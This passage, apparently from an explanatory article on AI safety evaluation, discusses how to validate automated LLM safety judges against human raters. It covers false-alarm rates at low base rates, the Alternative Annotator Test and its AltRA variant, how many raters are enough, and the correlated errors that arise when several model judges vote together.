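The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but on ordinary responses its flags overstate the harmfulness rate by a factor of nearly 11, and 92% of them are false alarms. The researchers could try to subtract the false alarms, but their sample contains only 50 harmless responses. Five false alarms among 50 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate between about 4% and 21%, a range far too wide for estimating a harmfulness rate of 1%.

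This problem affects the results for IndicSafe's safest models. GPT-4o labelled 1.0% of Grok-3's responses unsafe and 2.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's. If the human sample was evenly spread across the ten models, it contained 300 Grok-3 responses, only about three of which GPT-4o had flagged. In a separate review of 400 responses from various models, the researchers found 33 unsafe responses labelled safe and 15 harmless ones labelled unsafe. Errors may be rarer for the safest models, but error rates close to these would far exceed the gap between 1.0% and 2.6%.

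When flags are rare, people can read every flagged response, which for Grok-3 would mean about 59 out of 6,000. They also need to read a random sample of the responses the judge passed, but it is harder to make that sample large enough. Even if none of 300 sampled responses were harmful, the judge could still be missing harm in up to 1% of the responses it passes, which is as high as the rate of harm it reported.

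### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Researchers still have to decide how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid setting a fixed threshold by asking whether the judge matches the other raters about as well as one of the raters does. With Anna, Ben and Carla, the test works as follows:

1. All three people and the judge label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
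2. Leave out Anna. On each item, compare her label and the judge's label with Ben's and Carla's.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matches Ben and Carla at least as well as Anna does, and the share on which Anna matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Anna's share, because the judge is cheaper. The suggested value is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Then test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result.
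5. Repeat this for Ben and Carla, and correct for having run three tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the raters, which here means two of the three.

When only Anna calls the dog response harmful and the judge calls it harmless, the judge scores higher than Anna and the same as Ben and Carla. If the judge agrees with Anna, it scores the same as all three. With three raters and two labels, a judge can score lower than a rater only on items where all three raters agree.

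The test assumes that the panel's collective opinion is a good proxy for the right answer. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority label gets the best possible score, so a judge that has learned the panel's mistakes can also pass. They therefore recommend using experts, or at least highly trained raters, and allow researchers who know the task to serve as raters. If all the raters work in one laboratory, a pass shows only that the judge could replace a colleague from that laboratory.

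The allowance can also be too large for safety. Suppose three experts agree that 12 of 100 responses are harmful and the other 88 are harmless, and the judge labels everything harmless. When the judge is compared with any one expert, it matches the other two experts as well as that expert does on 88% of responses, while the expert does at least as well as the judge on 100%. The gap of 12 points is significantly smaller than the allowance of 20 (p is about 0.008), so the judge would pass even though it never detects harm.

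Calderon and colleagues saw a similar effect in a dataset of summaries, 89% of which people had given the top score for factual consistency. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores passed the test for factual consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest giving rare labels more weight. When validating a safety judge, a team should also report separately how many harmful responses it missed.

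### What a passing judge can miss

A judge can match people's typical label without showing how they disagree. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge passes if the data show with enough confidence that disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by no more than 10%.

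They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations. In 49 of those 71, agreement (alpha) was higher with the judge than with people alone. This suggests the judge gave the common answer more often than a typical person did, which is a drawback in studies of disagreement.

The researchers then simulated a large and a small group of raters who disagreed about the correct labels. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. If each rater's group is known, the researchers suggest testing the judge separately within each group, which requires at least three raters from that group on every item. If not, they suggest a stricter version of the test, which a judge also fails if it raises agreement too much.

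The make-up of a small panel can determine whether an automated judge looks right. If a judge rated the DICES conversation about the lynching tree as safe, most panels of three White raters would agree, and most panels of three Black raters would disagree.

There is less direct evidence from real safety data than from simulations. The clearest example is Movva and colleagues' study of DICES, in which GPT-4 tracked the average rating well but missed the differences between ethnic groups. Newer models have trouble matching even the part of DICES ratings that raters share. In tests by Omar and colleagues, three human raters had an alpha of 0.20, and replacing one of them with a model lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.16 for ten of 11 models. This kind of test means little when people barely agree, because in the simulations a judge that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below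 0.1. The researchers therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is 0.2 or above.

### When three raters are enough

Checking a judge against a clear policy takes far fewer people than estimating public opinion. A few people who know the policy well can supply the intended answers, and the rest of the budget can go towards more items. But three people are too few to measure what share of the public would object to a response, so they can't validate a judge that is supposed to predict that share.

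But a written guideline doesn't guarantee that a policy is clear. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten professional raters work on seven labelling tasks. Each task had 1,500 items, and five raters labelled each item. Before each task, all ten raters labelled about 50 items and asked questions, and the researchers revised the guideline. Agreement afterwards still ranged from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39, for a yes/no question about medical privacy, to 0.84, for sorting bills into 31 categories.

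If we treat these kappas as the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.94 for the average of three raters on the billing task. The privacy task would need about 24 raters to match that. A pilot with several raters can show whether a safety policy is more like the billing task or the privacy task. If agreement stays low after the team has clarified the rules, either three raters are too few or the question is a matter of opinion.

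### Can several automated judges replace people?

A team could avoid human labels by trusting judges from different companies when they agree, if the judges' errors were independent. In that case, if five judges were each right 80% of the time and the team kept only the items on which at least four agreed, fewer than 1% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

BabelSafe used this rule with models from five companies, and people disagreed with the resulting labels much more often. On the sampled responses, which the researchers had designed to be borderline, individual raters matched the models' label 72.6% of the time. If every response had been equally difficult and the raters' errors independent, a majority of ten would have matched it about 89% of the time. The majority actually matched it 82.7% of the time. On the other responses, about 45 of 260, the majority rejected the models' label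 or the raters split evenly. The models may have shared a mistake, or the crowdworkers may have misread some of the rules.

This fits the earlier measurements of correlated errors, in which ten judges provided as much information about safety as 2.9 independent ones. A second automated judge also added little in PADMÉ, where filtering with the first raised agreement with the human majority from 73.3% to 84.2% and filtering with the second raised it only to 84.6%. People had supported the intended label on eight of ten sampled pairs that the second filter removed, so that filter mostly discarded good data, though ten pairs are too few to be sure.

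Combining answers has had mixed results in the replacement tests. Calderon and colleagues found that combining models and prompts did no better than giving a single model a few examples. Omar and colleagues took a majority vote over several prompts to the same model, which raised passes modestly, from 71 to 83 out of 201. Different prompts can't remove an error that comes from the model itself.

Several automated judges are more useful for deciding which items people should read. Items on which the judges disagree are often difficult, so they are good candidates for human review. People should still read some of the items on which the judges agree, since judges that make the same mistake will agree.
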